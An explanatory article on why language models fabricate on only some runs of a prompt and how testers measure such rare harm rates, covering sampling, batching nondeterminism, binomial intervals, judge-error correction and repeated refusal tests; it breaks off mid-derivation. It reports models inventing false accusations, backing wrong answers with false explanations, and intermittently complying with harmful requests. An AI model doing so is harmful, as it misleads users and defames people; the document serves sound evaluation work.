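# Intermittent AI fabrication: measuring, proving and regulating harm that occurs on only some runs of the same prompt

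## Why the same prompt sometimes fabricates

Intermittent fabrication occurs when a language model invents a false statement and presents it as fact on some runs of a prompt but not on others. A language model is a program, built from large amounts of text, that writes an answer to a prompt piece by piece. Each run produces one answer. Many researchers call fabrication "hallucination", a word that also covers several other kinds of error.

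Suppose a company offers an assistant that summarises lawsuits, and users ask it about one particular case 100,000 times a month. Nearly every summary is accurate, but 1 in 2,000 contains an accusation against a named person that appears nowhere in the court papers, or about 50 false accusations a month. The example is invented, but it resembles Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation case over a chatbot's account of a lawsuit.

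The harm rate of a prompt is the probability that one run, under stated conditions, produces the harmful output. Here the rate is 1/2,000. Multiplying it by the number of runs gives the expected number of harmful outputs. A rate this low is hard for any one user to notice. Someone who receives the accusation and runs the prompt again to check will almost certainly get a summary without it.

At higher rates, a few attempts are enough to show the effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes three attempts to get Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday from DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, but the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong. In other cases, some runs give the right answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model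 that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, on some runs and the incorrect G12D on others.

### How a model draws an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, taken from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens at each token. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

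pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between scores and shifts probability from the highest-scoring token to lower-scoring ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

To choose each token, the software lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, takes a number from a pseudo-random generator, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The generator is deterministic, and a number called the seed fixes the whole sequence of draws, so the same seed and exactly the same probabilities produce the same text. Hydari and Iqbal include a script that shows this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model, which should write identical text from the same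 seed.

Now let the lawsuit summary reach the words "According to the complaint, the architect, Daniel Marsh,". Suppose that only four tokens have a score worth considering, and that each is a whole word: "missed" (8.0), "exceeded" (6.0), "ignored" (5.0) and "forged" (0.57). The complaint does say that Marsh missed deadlines, exceeded the budget and ignored the client's changes. It contains nothing about forgery. The formula gives these probabilities:

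| Temperature | missed | exceeded | ignored | forged | Runs with "forged" per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.843 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.0005 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 0.711 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 0.0050 | 500 |

At temperature 1, "forged" occupies the interval from 0.9995 to 1, so a draw of 0.9997 selects it. The model then computes its next scores for a text in which Marsh forged something, and the most likely continuations are documents that architects sign. "A safety certificate" might have a probability of 0.6, and "an inspector's signature" 0.3. A date follows, then perhaps a victim. Each detail can be highly probable given the words before it, even though none is true. The harm rate of the whole answer is therefore close to the probability of "forged", which is 0.0005.

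Many systems discard the least likely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.95, "forged" would drop out of the table's middle row. But a rate of 1 in 2,000 (0.0005) can still arise from two moderately unlikely choices in succession, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.005, or from ten separate places in a long summary that each carry a risk of 1 in 20,000.

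Measurements support the idea that a few tokens settle an answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tracked how widely a model's probabilities were spread at each token. At most steps, one token had nearly all the probability. At a few, which they call commitment steps, several tokens shared it, and the one chosen fixed the subject or the answer. These steps are hard to find from the outside. In 500 full-sentence answers, the step with the widest spread was the one that gave the answer in only 20% of cases.

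In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) use the term "snowballing" for a model carrying an early mistake forward. They built questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false explanation. When shown those false explanations separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. So the models produced the false explanations because the wrong answer was already in the text, not simply because they lacked information.

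*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in longer answers from open models. After one claim that a web search could not support, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Hard topics also produce runs of errors, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The paper's title somewhat overstates its findings, because the larger models started inventing claims less often and still had a higher share of supported claims overall.

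### Intermittent fabrication and consistent error

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for intermittent errors, which depend on details irrelevant to the question, such as the random seed. They distinguish these from consistent errors, which are false answers that a model gives on nearly every run of a prompt, because the causes differ. A model that has picked up a common misconception from its training text, for example, will repeat it whatever the seed. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) shares an author with the Farquhar paper but uses "confabulation" for the opposite kind, errors that persist under every rewording and setting, so readers have to check which meaning is intended.

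Kim and colleagues took questions that two mid-size open models had answered wrongly and retried them with other wordings, instructions and sampling settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one variant produced the right answer. For 36%, every answer was wrong and stated without any sign of doubt. For the remaining 2%, every answer was also wrong, but the model admitted uncertainty at least once. The 62% covers more than intermittent fabrication, since it includes answers that changed only because the wording did. Many of the errors that no variant corrected turned out to be guesses. When one of the variants invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%.

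In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each question that a model got wrong at temperature zero and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Asking again does not protect against self-consistent errors, and a detector based on disagreement between answers did about as well on them as guessing, and sometimes worse.

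That study starts with answers that are wrong at temperature zero, so it excludes cases like the lawsuit summary, which is right at temperature zero. A prompt that fails once in 2,000 runs would never have been counted. The decline in inconsistent errors is therefore not evidence that rare fabrications are disappearing from larger models.

The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't use a temperature of zero. Software instead treats zero as an instruction to skip the random draw and take the top token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Under ideal conditions, every run of a prompt then gives the same output, so its harm rate is either 0 or 1. For Marsh it is 0, because "missed" is the top token by a wide margin and every summary begins with the missed deadlines.

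For other prompts, temperature zero turns an intermittent error into a consistent one. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The possible first tokens of the right answer, including "Saint", "St" and "C", have a combined probability of 0.501, but the most probable of them reaches only 0.244. The most probable token overall is "Mos", at 0.312, which starts a wrong answer. About half of all runs would begin correctly at temperature 1, but every run begins with "Mos" at temperature zero. The user then no longer sees the answer change between runs, which was the only available warning.

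Split spellings of this sort occur mostly in small models and models without instruction training. In large instruction-trained models, the wrong token is more often simply more probable than the right answer. Still, in the instruction-trained models that Yeom and colleagues tested, the start of the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, and this share rose with model size.

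Average fabrication rates over many prompts hardly change with temperature. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of unsupported claims in answers about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature 1. On the legal cases alone, it was 44.8% and 46.1%. These figures would fit a model that makes mostly the same errors on every run. They would also fit a model in which temperature zero removes some fabrications but makes others occur on every run, since the two effects could cancel out in the average. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence about reasoning errors. On one subset of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.00 at temperature 1 and 0.03 at temperature zero, so random sampling can hardly explain the errors.

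Testers face the converse risk, because a test of the lawsuit prompt at temperature zero would return a perfect summary and reveal nothing about a product that runs at temperature 1. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that tests with one fixed output per prompt understate rare and dangerous answers. This is part of a wider polemic against deterministic inference, but readers can accept the point without accepting the whole polemic.

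Some models don't let testers control the temperature, so a tester who sets it to zero may change nothing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support a temperature parameter, yet a request that includes one produces no error when sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the parameter, but it has no effect. Fan and colleagues note that Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0.

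### Why hosted models vary even at temperature zero

Without random sampling, the same input should produce the same text. On hosted services it often doesn't, because of how computers add numbers.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it keeps a limited number of digits for each value. If it kept three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. The fullest account of how this affects language models is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. In one of its demonstrations, a program shuffled the same eight numbers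 10,000 times, added them up after each shuffle, and got 102 different totals.

The post attributes the change in the order of addition to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together to make better use of its graphics chip. If the batch is large, each of the chip's parallel cores can add up a complete sum by itself. If it is small, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits a single sum among several of them and combines the parts at the end, which adds the same numbers in a different order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and therefore on what other people are asking at that moment. A common alternative explanation is that the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. He tested this by repeatedly multiplying the same two matrices on such a chip, and the results agreed to the last bit every time.

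A system is batch-invariant if its answer to a request does not depend on how many other requests the server processes in the same batch. Ordinary serving software is not batch-invariant, so users see unexplained variation even though the server would return identical results for an identical batch.

He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model. At temperature zero, the model wrote 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each for the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The completions included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". He then replaced the routines that do the adding with slower, batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 completions were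 identical.

Queens is part of New York City, so this first fork did not produce a falsehood. The post did not check the later forks for truth, so the experiment is evidence only that wording varies between runs. But the rarer branch appeared in 8 of 1,000 runs, which is sixteen times the harm rate in the lawsuit example. If one branch had been true and the other false, the harm rate would have been considerable even at temperature zero.

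Whether that can happen on a given prompt depends on how close the leading candidates are. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times in batches of different make-up and recorded the probabilities instead of the text. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the softmax formula. With two candidates, a small change in the gap between their scores shifts a probability p by roughly p(1 − p) times that change, so the shift is largest when p is 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1. The pattern held for four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and on four kinds of chip.

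Rounding can therefore change the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the prompts at risk of fabrication at temperature zero are those where a false token scores almost the same as a true one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and either "eggs", at 0.500, or "butter", at 0.499, where a rounding difference is enough to reverse the order. In the Marsh example, "missed" leads "forged" by 7.43 points, which is too large a gap for rounding to reverse. At temperature zero, the model would not write "forged" at that point in the summary, however busy the server was.

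A fixed seed does not help here, because it controls the random draws but not the probabilities. At temperatures above zero, a slight shift in the probabilities changes which draws select which token, so the same draw can produce a different token.

Batching may not be the only cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also attributes variation in hosted models to quantization, the storing of a model's numbers at lower precision, and to other server-side effects. For open models, it attributes variation to routines in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab rules out that cause for the ordinary running of a model. The cause may differ between software installations. *The Deterministic Horizon* also found that results within a session tended to shift together, so thousands of test questions amounted to far fewer independent trials.

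### Prompts that only seem the same

The model often receives different inputs even when the user types the same words twice, although the discussion so far has assumed identical inputs. The model responds to everything the product sends it, and the user cannot see most of that.

- The conversation history goes in with each new question. An error made early in a chat becomes part of the input for what follows. In the research questions of *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first answer came back in later ones. The share ran from under 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20% for GPT-5.2.
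- Deployers, the companies that offer a model to users in a product, put hidden instructions ahead of the user's question. These set the tone, the length, the tools available and sometimes the date. One edited line changes the input for every user.
- An assistant that searches the web or a document store adds the retrieved pages to the prompt, and the results can change from one hour to the next. A page about a different architect called Marsh, one who really did forge a certificate, would raise the score of "forged" considerably.
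- Some assistants keep a memory of earlier conversations and insert notes from it. Two people who ask an identical question may be sending quite different prompts.
- Providers sometimes replace the model behind an unchanged name. Joshi and colleagues point out that OpenAI warns of small changes in output over time and returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which helps users to track such changes.

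Hydari and Iqbal also list live databases, clocks and automatic retries as sources of variation in products that take actions as well as write text. No seed or temperature setting keeps any of these constant.

For this reason the definition of the harm rate includes the words "under stated conditions". The figure of 1 in 2,000 is based on the assumption that all 100,000 monthly requests reach the model with the same full input. Suppose that only 5% of them pick up the page about the other Marsh, and that the false accusation appears in 1 in 100 of those runs and never in the rest. There would still be 50 false accusations a month, but a tester who repeated the question without that page would never find one, while a tester who included it would expect one in about every 100 runs.

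## Measuring one prompt's rate by repeated runs

To estimate the harm rate of one prompt, a tester runs it many times and counts the harmful outputs. The tester fixes the conditions, writes down what counts as a fabrication, chooses the number of runs, judges each output and reports an interval, in that order. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to judge the outputs correctly and make sure the runs resemble what users get.

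### Conditions and definitions

Someone testing the lawsuit assistant should send the prompt through the product itself, with its hidden instructions, retrieved court papers, temperature setting and output filters. Running the model alone through its developer's API would measure a different rate. The tester should also record the model version and the date.

Raising the temperature does not always raise the failure rate, so a tester cannot assume that a high-temperature result is the worst case. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, up to 100 times each on four models. Three models failed about as often at temperature 0.8 as at zero. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, failed in about 8% of runs at temperature zero but only about 3% at 0.8.

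The tester also needs a definition that settles borderline cases. Suppose a summary mentions "allegations of misconduct" against Marsh, when the complaint alleges only delays, overspending and ignored instructions. The tester has to decide whether that counts before reading any outputs, because a decision made afterwards can move the rate in whichever direction suits. Broadwater applied three definitions of failure to the same 9,000 answers from each model, all at temperature zero:

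| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS under the first definition, 11 times as often under the second and 2.5 times as often under the third.

A definition can also leave out a kind of error. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) used a language model to judge an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The judge could file problems under intent, brand voice or personalisation. It wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or wrong cart contents, and filed 113 of them under brand voice. None of the notes led to a failed test, because the pass/fail check did not use the judge's scores.

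### From a count to an interval

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of producing the fabrication, and that no run affects another. The number of fabrications in n runs then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of seeing exactly k is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For k = 0 this reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The lawsuit prompt has a p of 0.0005, and 0.9995 to the power of 100 is 0.951, so a test of 100 runs finds no fabrications about 95% of the time.

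In practice, a tester does not know p and has to estimate it from the number of fabrications observed. The standard tool is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many fabrications or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or more. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests. For 3 fabrications in 1,000 runs, the interval is roughly 0.06% to 0.87%. At 100,000 requests a month, that range corresponds to about 60 to 870 false accusations a month.

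The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at such low counts. For 3 fabrications in 1,000 runs, it puts the lower end of the interval below zero. For 0 fabrications in any number of runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the rate was exactly zero.

When none of n runs produces a fabrication, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is zero, and testers usually put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. The upper bound is then the rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. After 300 runs without a fabrication, the upper bound is 0.99%, and the rule of three gives 1%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also uses one-sided limits where no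 failures occurred, and two-sided exact intervals where some did. One of its direct counts found 8 failures in 100,000 runs, giving an exact interval of about 3 to 16 per 100,000.

For the lawsuit prompt, the formulas give these figures:

| Runs | Chance of seeing no fabrication | Upper bound if none appears | False accusations a month at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 2.95% | 2,950 |
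| 300 | 86% | 0.99% | 990 |
| 1,000 | 61% | 0.30% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 22% | 0.10% | 100 |
| 6,000 | 5% | 0.05% | 50 |

A tester therefore needs about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the accusation at least once. Measuring its rate precisely takes many more. A test of 6,000 runs would typically find 3 fabrications, giving a confidence interval for the rate of 0.01% to 0.15%, or 10 to 146 accusations a month. With 50 fabrications in 100,000 runs, the interval narrows to 0.037% to 0.066%.

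Lower rates soon become impractical to measure by counting failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate for question templates on which a model never failed, and a bound that low takes more than half a million runs. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by making the rare output more frequent and then correcting the estimate to account for the change.

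The runs needed to measure a rate like the lawsuit example's can be cheap. Broadwater put the cost of generating and judging 11,250 short answers at about $0.95. At that price, 6,000 runs would cost around 50 cents, though generating a long lawsuit with a larger model could cost many times more.

The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. Broadwater suggests that testers could stop once the estimate settles, and found little gain in precision beyond 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Stopping then may be reasonable for failure rates of several percent, but on the lawsuit prompt the estimate would probably stay at zero through all 50 runs and look settled throughout. If a test decides whether a product passes, it also raises the question of how often a sound product may fail by bad luck.

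### Runs that are not independent

The binomial model assumes independent runs, and a hosted service can violate that assumption without the tester noticing. Some services cache an answer and return it when the same request arrives again, so a thousand requests might contain a single draw. A test script that sends the same seed every time can have a similar effect. In an earlier paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater checked for reused outputs and found exactly 100 separate samples for every combination of prompt and temperature. At temperatures above zero, long answers that match word for word are a warning sign.

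Shared server conditions have a subtler effect. If results within a session shift together, as in *The Deterministic Horizon*, each extra run adds less information than a run in a new session would. Survey statisticians handle the same problem with a standard approximation:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each session and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same session. If the correlation is 0.05, 1,000 runs in ten sessions of 100 give about as much information as 168 independent runs. If none of the 1,000 contains a fabrication, the upper bound on the fabrication rate is about 1.8%, but a tester who treated the runs as independent would have reported 0.3%. Broadwater acknowledges that the uncertainty estimates in the study may be too optimistic for this reason.

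Spreading the runs over different hours and days and comparing the counts from each session helps show whether the rate varies. If the fabrications cluster in certain sessions, some condition probably differs between sessions. For example, the search tool may retrieve a page about another Marsh only on some days. The tester should then measure a separate rate for each condition.

### Judging the outputs

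People can check 300 summaries against the court papers, but checking 100,000 would take years, so testers often use a language model as the judge. The model misses some fabrications and wrongly flags some sound answers. When fabrications are rare, the wrong flags distort the measured rate more than the misses do, because most answers are sound.

Suppose the judge is very good, catching 90% of fabrications and wrongly flagging only 0.5% of sound answers. In 100,000 runs of the lawsuit prompt, 50 summaries contain the accusation. The judge flags 45 of those and about 500 of the other 99,950. Only about 1 flag in 12 is correct, and a tester who reported the flag rate as the harm rate would give 0.54%, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.05%.

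Measured error rates are often worse. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, compared a judge's labels with human labels on 500 answers and found that they agreed on 90.8%. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers, but it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 14%. At that rate, a judge checking 2,000 lawsuit summaries would raise about 274 false flags alongside the one real accusation.

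*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. On a set of synthetic test cases, the company's judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real. The team then chose a judge model for each type of failure, tightened the definitions, and in most cases required up to five repeated judgements to agree before raising a flag. That left 88 flags, 43 of them real. The team tuned the system on the same test cases, so it may do less well on new ones. Requiring agreement also means that one lenient judgement is enough to let a real failure through.

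Another time, a vendor upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy judge, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become worse. The fixed conditions of a test should therefore include the judge's version and instructions.

#### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can remove their average effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect tests of any kind, such as medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in the form that suits a failure rate:

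h = (q − f) / (c − f)

Here h is the harm rate, q is the share of answers the judge flags, f is the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, and c is the share of fabrications it catches. In the lawsuit example, (0.0054475 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.0005, which is the true rate.

The formula works here only because f is known exactly. If the tester believed f to be 0.4%, the corrected rate would be 0.16%, three times too high. If the tester believed it to be 0.6%, the corrected rate would be negative. To find f and c, people have to label a sample of answers that the judge has also labelled, and that sample has its own random error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the same notation is

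[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − h)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + h² c(1 − c)/m₁ ] / (c − f)²

with n the number of runs, m₀ the number of sound answers that people labelled and m₁ the number of fabrications that they labelled. Suppose people label 1,000 sound answers. The middle term alone then produces a standard error of 0.25%, five times the harm rate itself. To bring it down to 0.01%, they would have to label about 620,000.

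Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge is more precise than people labelling the same number of randomly chosen answers. A judge that recognises sound and faulty answers equally well has the greatest advantage when about half the answers are faulty. For the lawsuit prompt, their condition implies that the corrected judge's variance is about 12 times that of human labelling, even if the judge scores unlimited runs.

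The correction also depends on c − f, the gap between the two rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a small gap magnifies every error in the inputs, and that error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. On biology questions, one judge had a gap of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for two models can make the worse one appear better with high confidence. A company that replaces the model behind its lawsuit assistant should therefore measure the judge's error rates again. If the judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct. This happened in *Catching One in Five*, where a pass-or-fail check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects.

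#### When people must recheck the flags

When the harm rate is close to or below the judge's false-flag rate, most flags are likely to be wrong, so people need to recheck every one. The false-flag rate then no longer enters the calculation. In the lawsuit example, people would read only 545 of the 100,000 summaries and confirm 45 fabrications. Dividing by the judge's 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 50, or 0.05%, and the exact interval for the count, divided the same way, becomes 0.036% to 0.067%.

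The tester still needs to know the catch rate. Reading a random sample of the unflagged answers would hardly help to measure it, since only 5 of those 99,455 answers contain the accusation. The tester can instead insert false accusations into sound summaries and count how many the judge catches. Rohlfs and colleagues ran a similar test on 570 severe failures they had constructed, and the judges caught all of them. But the smallest group had only 12 cases, and catching all 12 is compatible with a catch rate of 73.5%. Constructed failures may also be easier to spot than real ones.

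A tester looking for one known fabrication may avoid much of the problem with a narrower check. A script could pick out every summary that contains "forged", "faked" or "falsified", and a person could read those. This check would miss every other invented accusation, so it would measure the rate of this accusation, not of fabrication in general.

### Repeated tests of refusals

Two studies have used repeated runs to measure refusals, where a model should decline a harmful request every time. The measurement problems are the same as for fabrication, although a failed refusal need not involve fabrication.

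Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1. Larsen suggests that rounding on the graphics chip may cause the changes at temperature 0.

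Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because the majority label from three runs matched the majority label from all 20 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 92.4% for a single run. But a majority label misses rare harm. Accurate summaries will outnumber false accusations however many times the tester runs the lawsuit prompt. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out rare harm, since a prompt that the model refused all 20 times could still have a compliance rate of up to 14%. The runs also came from four different temperatures, so even that limit doesn't apply to any single set of conditions.

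The size of the measured instability also depended on the judge. Two judges labelled the same 35,040 answers and agreed on 89.0%, according to the body of the paper, although the abstract gives 91.7%. Most of that agreement was on refusals. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both gave that label to only 1,417. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts had changing labels under one judge and 27.3% under the other, so the instability is not just an artefact of one judge.

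Broadwater's method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, adapts the stress tests engineers use on electronics. It treats each answer as a binomial trial and multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests to estimate how many will fail. In the main comparison, each model first answered the 90 prompts three times at temperature zero, as in an ordinary benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. Each model then answered the same prompts 100 times at the same temperature. Under the broadest definition of failure, GPT-OSS failed at a rate of about 7,800 per 100,000 requests and Gemma at about 19,500.

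Broadwater concludes that shallow testing conceals large differences between models, but extra runs cannot explain this gap. An average over three runs is noisier than an average over 100, but not systematically higher. Under the scoring scheme, which gives half a point to answers that neither refuse clearly nor cause harm, the labels from the 100 runs give Gemma about 0.88. That is too far below 0.978 to be chance, so the two stages must have differed in something besides the number of runs. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o mini assigned them, with a light manual check of 100 answers. Most of Gemma's failures were answers without an explicit refusal rather than harmful ones.

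Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts. The average failure rate was 7.50% with 5 runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150. Five runs were enough to estimate the average, but not to identify the prompts that fail. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the first five runs, 790 failed at least once in the full 150.

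The judge may have wrongly flagged some of those 790 prompts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 sound answer in 1,000, about 14% of flawless prompts will receive at least one false flag in 150 runs. That is close to the 16% of prompts that the 790 represent. When one of the researchers labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, 81.1% of the judge's flags proved correct, and the judge caught 76.0% of the failures.

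### Choosing which prompts to test deeply

A deployer with thousands of prompts can't run each one 6,000 times. One cheap way to choose is to run every prompt about five times and look for disagreement between the answers. The idea owes much to semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect confabulations. It groups together answers with the same meaning, so that differences in wording do not count, and then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

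H = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose a model answers the question about sotorasib five times. If all five answers name the same mutation, H is 0. If four name G12C and one names G12D, H is 0.50.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simpler version that compares only the final answers. They ran 130 prompts five times each on four models, at temperature 0.7, and took the most common answer as the model's response. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable format. The five answers disagreed in 99 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the response was wrong in 61 of those (62%). All five agreed in the other 421, and the response was wrong in 40 of those (9.5%).

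The 40 wrong answers were consistent errors, at least over five runs, so no measure of disagreement can detect them. They made up two-fifths of all the errors in the study. Testers can find such errors only by comparing an answer with a reliable source, such as the court papers, and a single run is often enough.

The screen also misses most rare fabrications. Five runs of the lawsuit prompt have a 1 in 400 chance of including the false accusation. Long answers are harder to screen because two accurate summaries may mention different facts and appear to disagree, so the tester would have to compare them claim by claim. The screen is best at finding prompts on which the model often gives conflicting answers.

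Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a statistical model on the results of the first five runs and on the wording and meaning of the prompts, and used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the failures that appeared in the deeper test, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. Choosing the prompts most similar in meaning to ones that had already failed did almost as well, at about 24%. For Gemma 3N E4B, which failed much less often, the top tenth of the trained ranking contained 18.7%.

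## Estimating rates too rare to count

Counting works well enough for a fabrication that appears in 1 run in 2,000. Suppose the company improves the lawsuit assistant until the false accusation appears in only 1 run in 10,000. At 100,000 requests a month, that is still 10 false accusations, but a test of 10,000 runs would have a 37% chance of finding none.

### Why counting becomes expensive

For rare events, the most useful measure of precision is the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself. If h is the harm rate and n the number of runs, counting gives a relative standard error of

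√((1 − h) / (h n))

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), a network engineering paper, gives the square of this formula, which applies equally to language models. When h is small, the number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/h, so measuring a fabrication that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs. The table shows the runs needed for a relative standard error of 10%, and their cost at an assumed 5 cents to generate and judge each summary of a long lawsuit.

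| Harm rate | False accusations at 100,000 requests a month | Runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 50 a month | 200,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 a month | 1 million | $50,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 a month | 10 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 every ten months | 100 million | $5 million |

These are the costs for a single prompt.

### Sampling from a model that errs more often

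Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing outputs from an altered model that produces the harmful output more often. Each harmful output then counts as less than one, to correct for the altered model's higher rate.

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model writes a particular text x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model writes it. The harm rate is the sum of P(x) over all harmful texts. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

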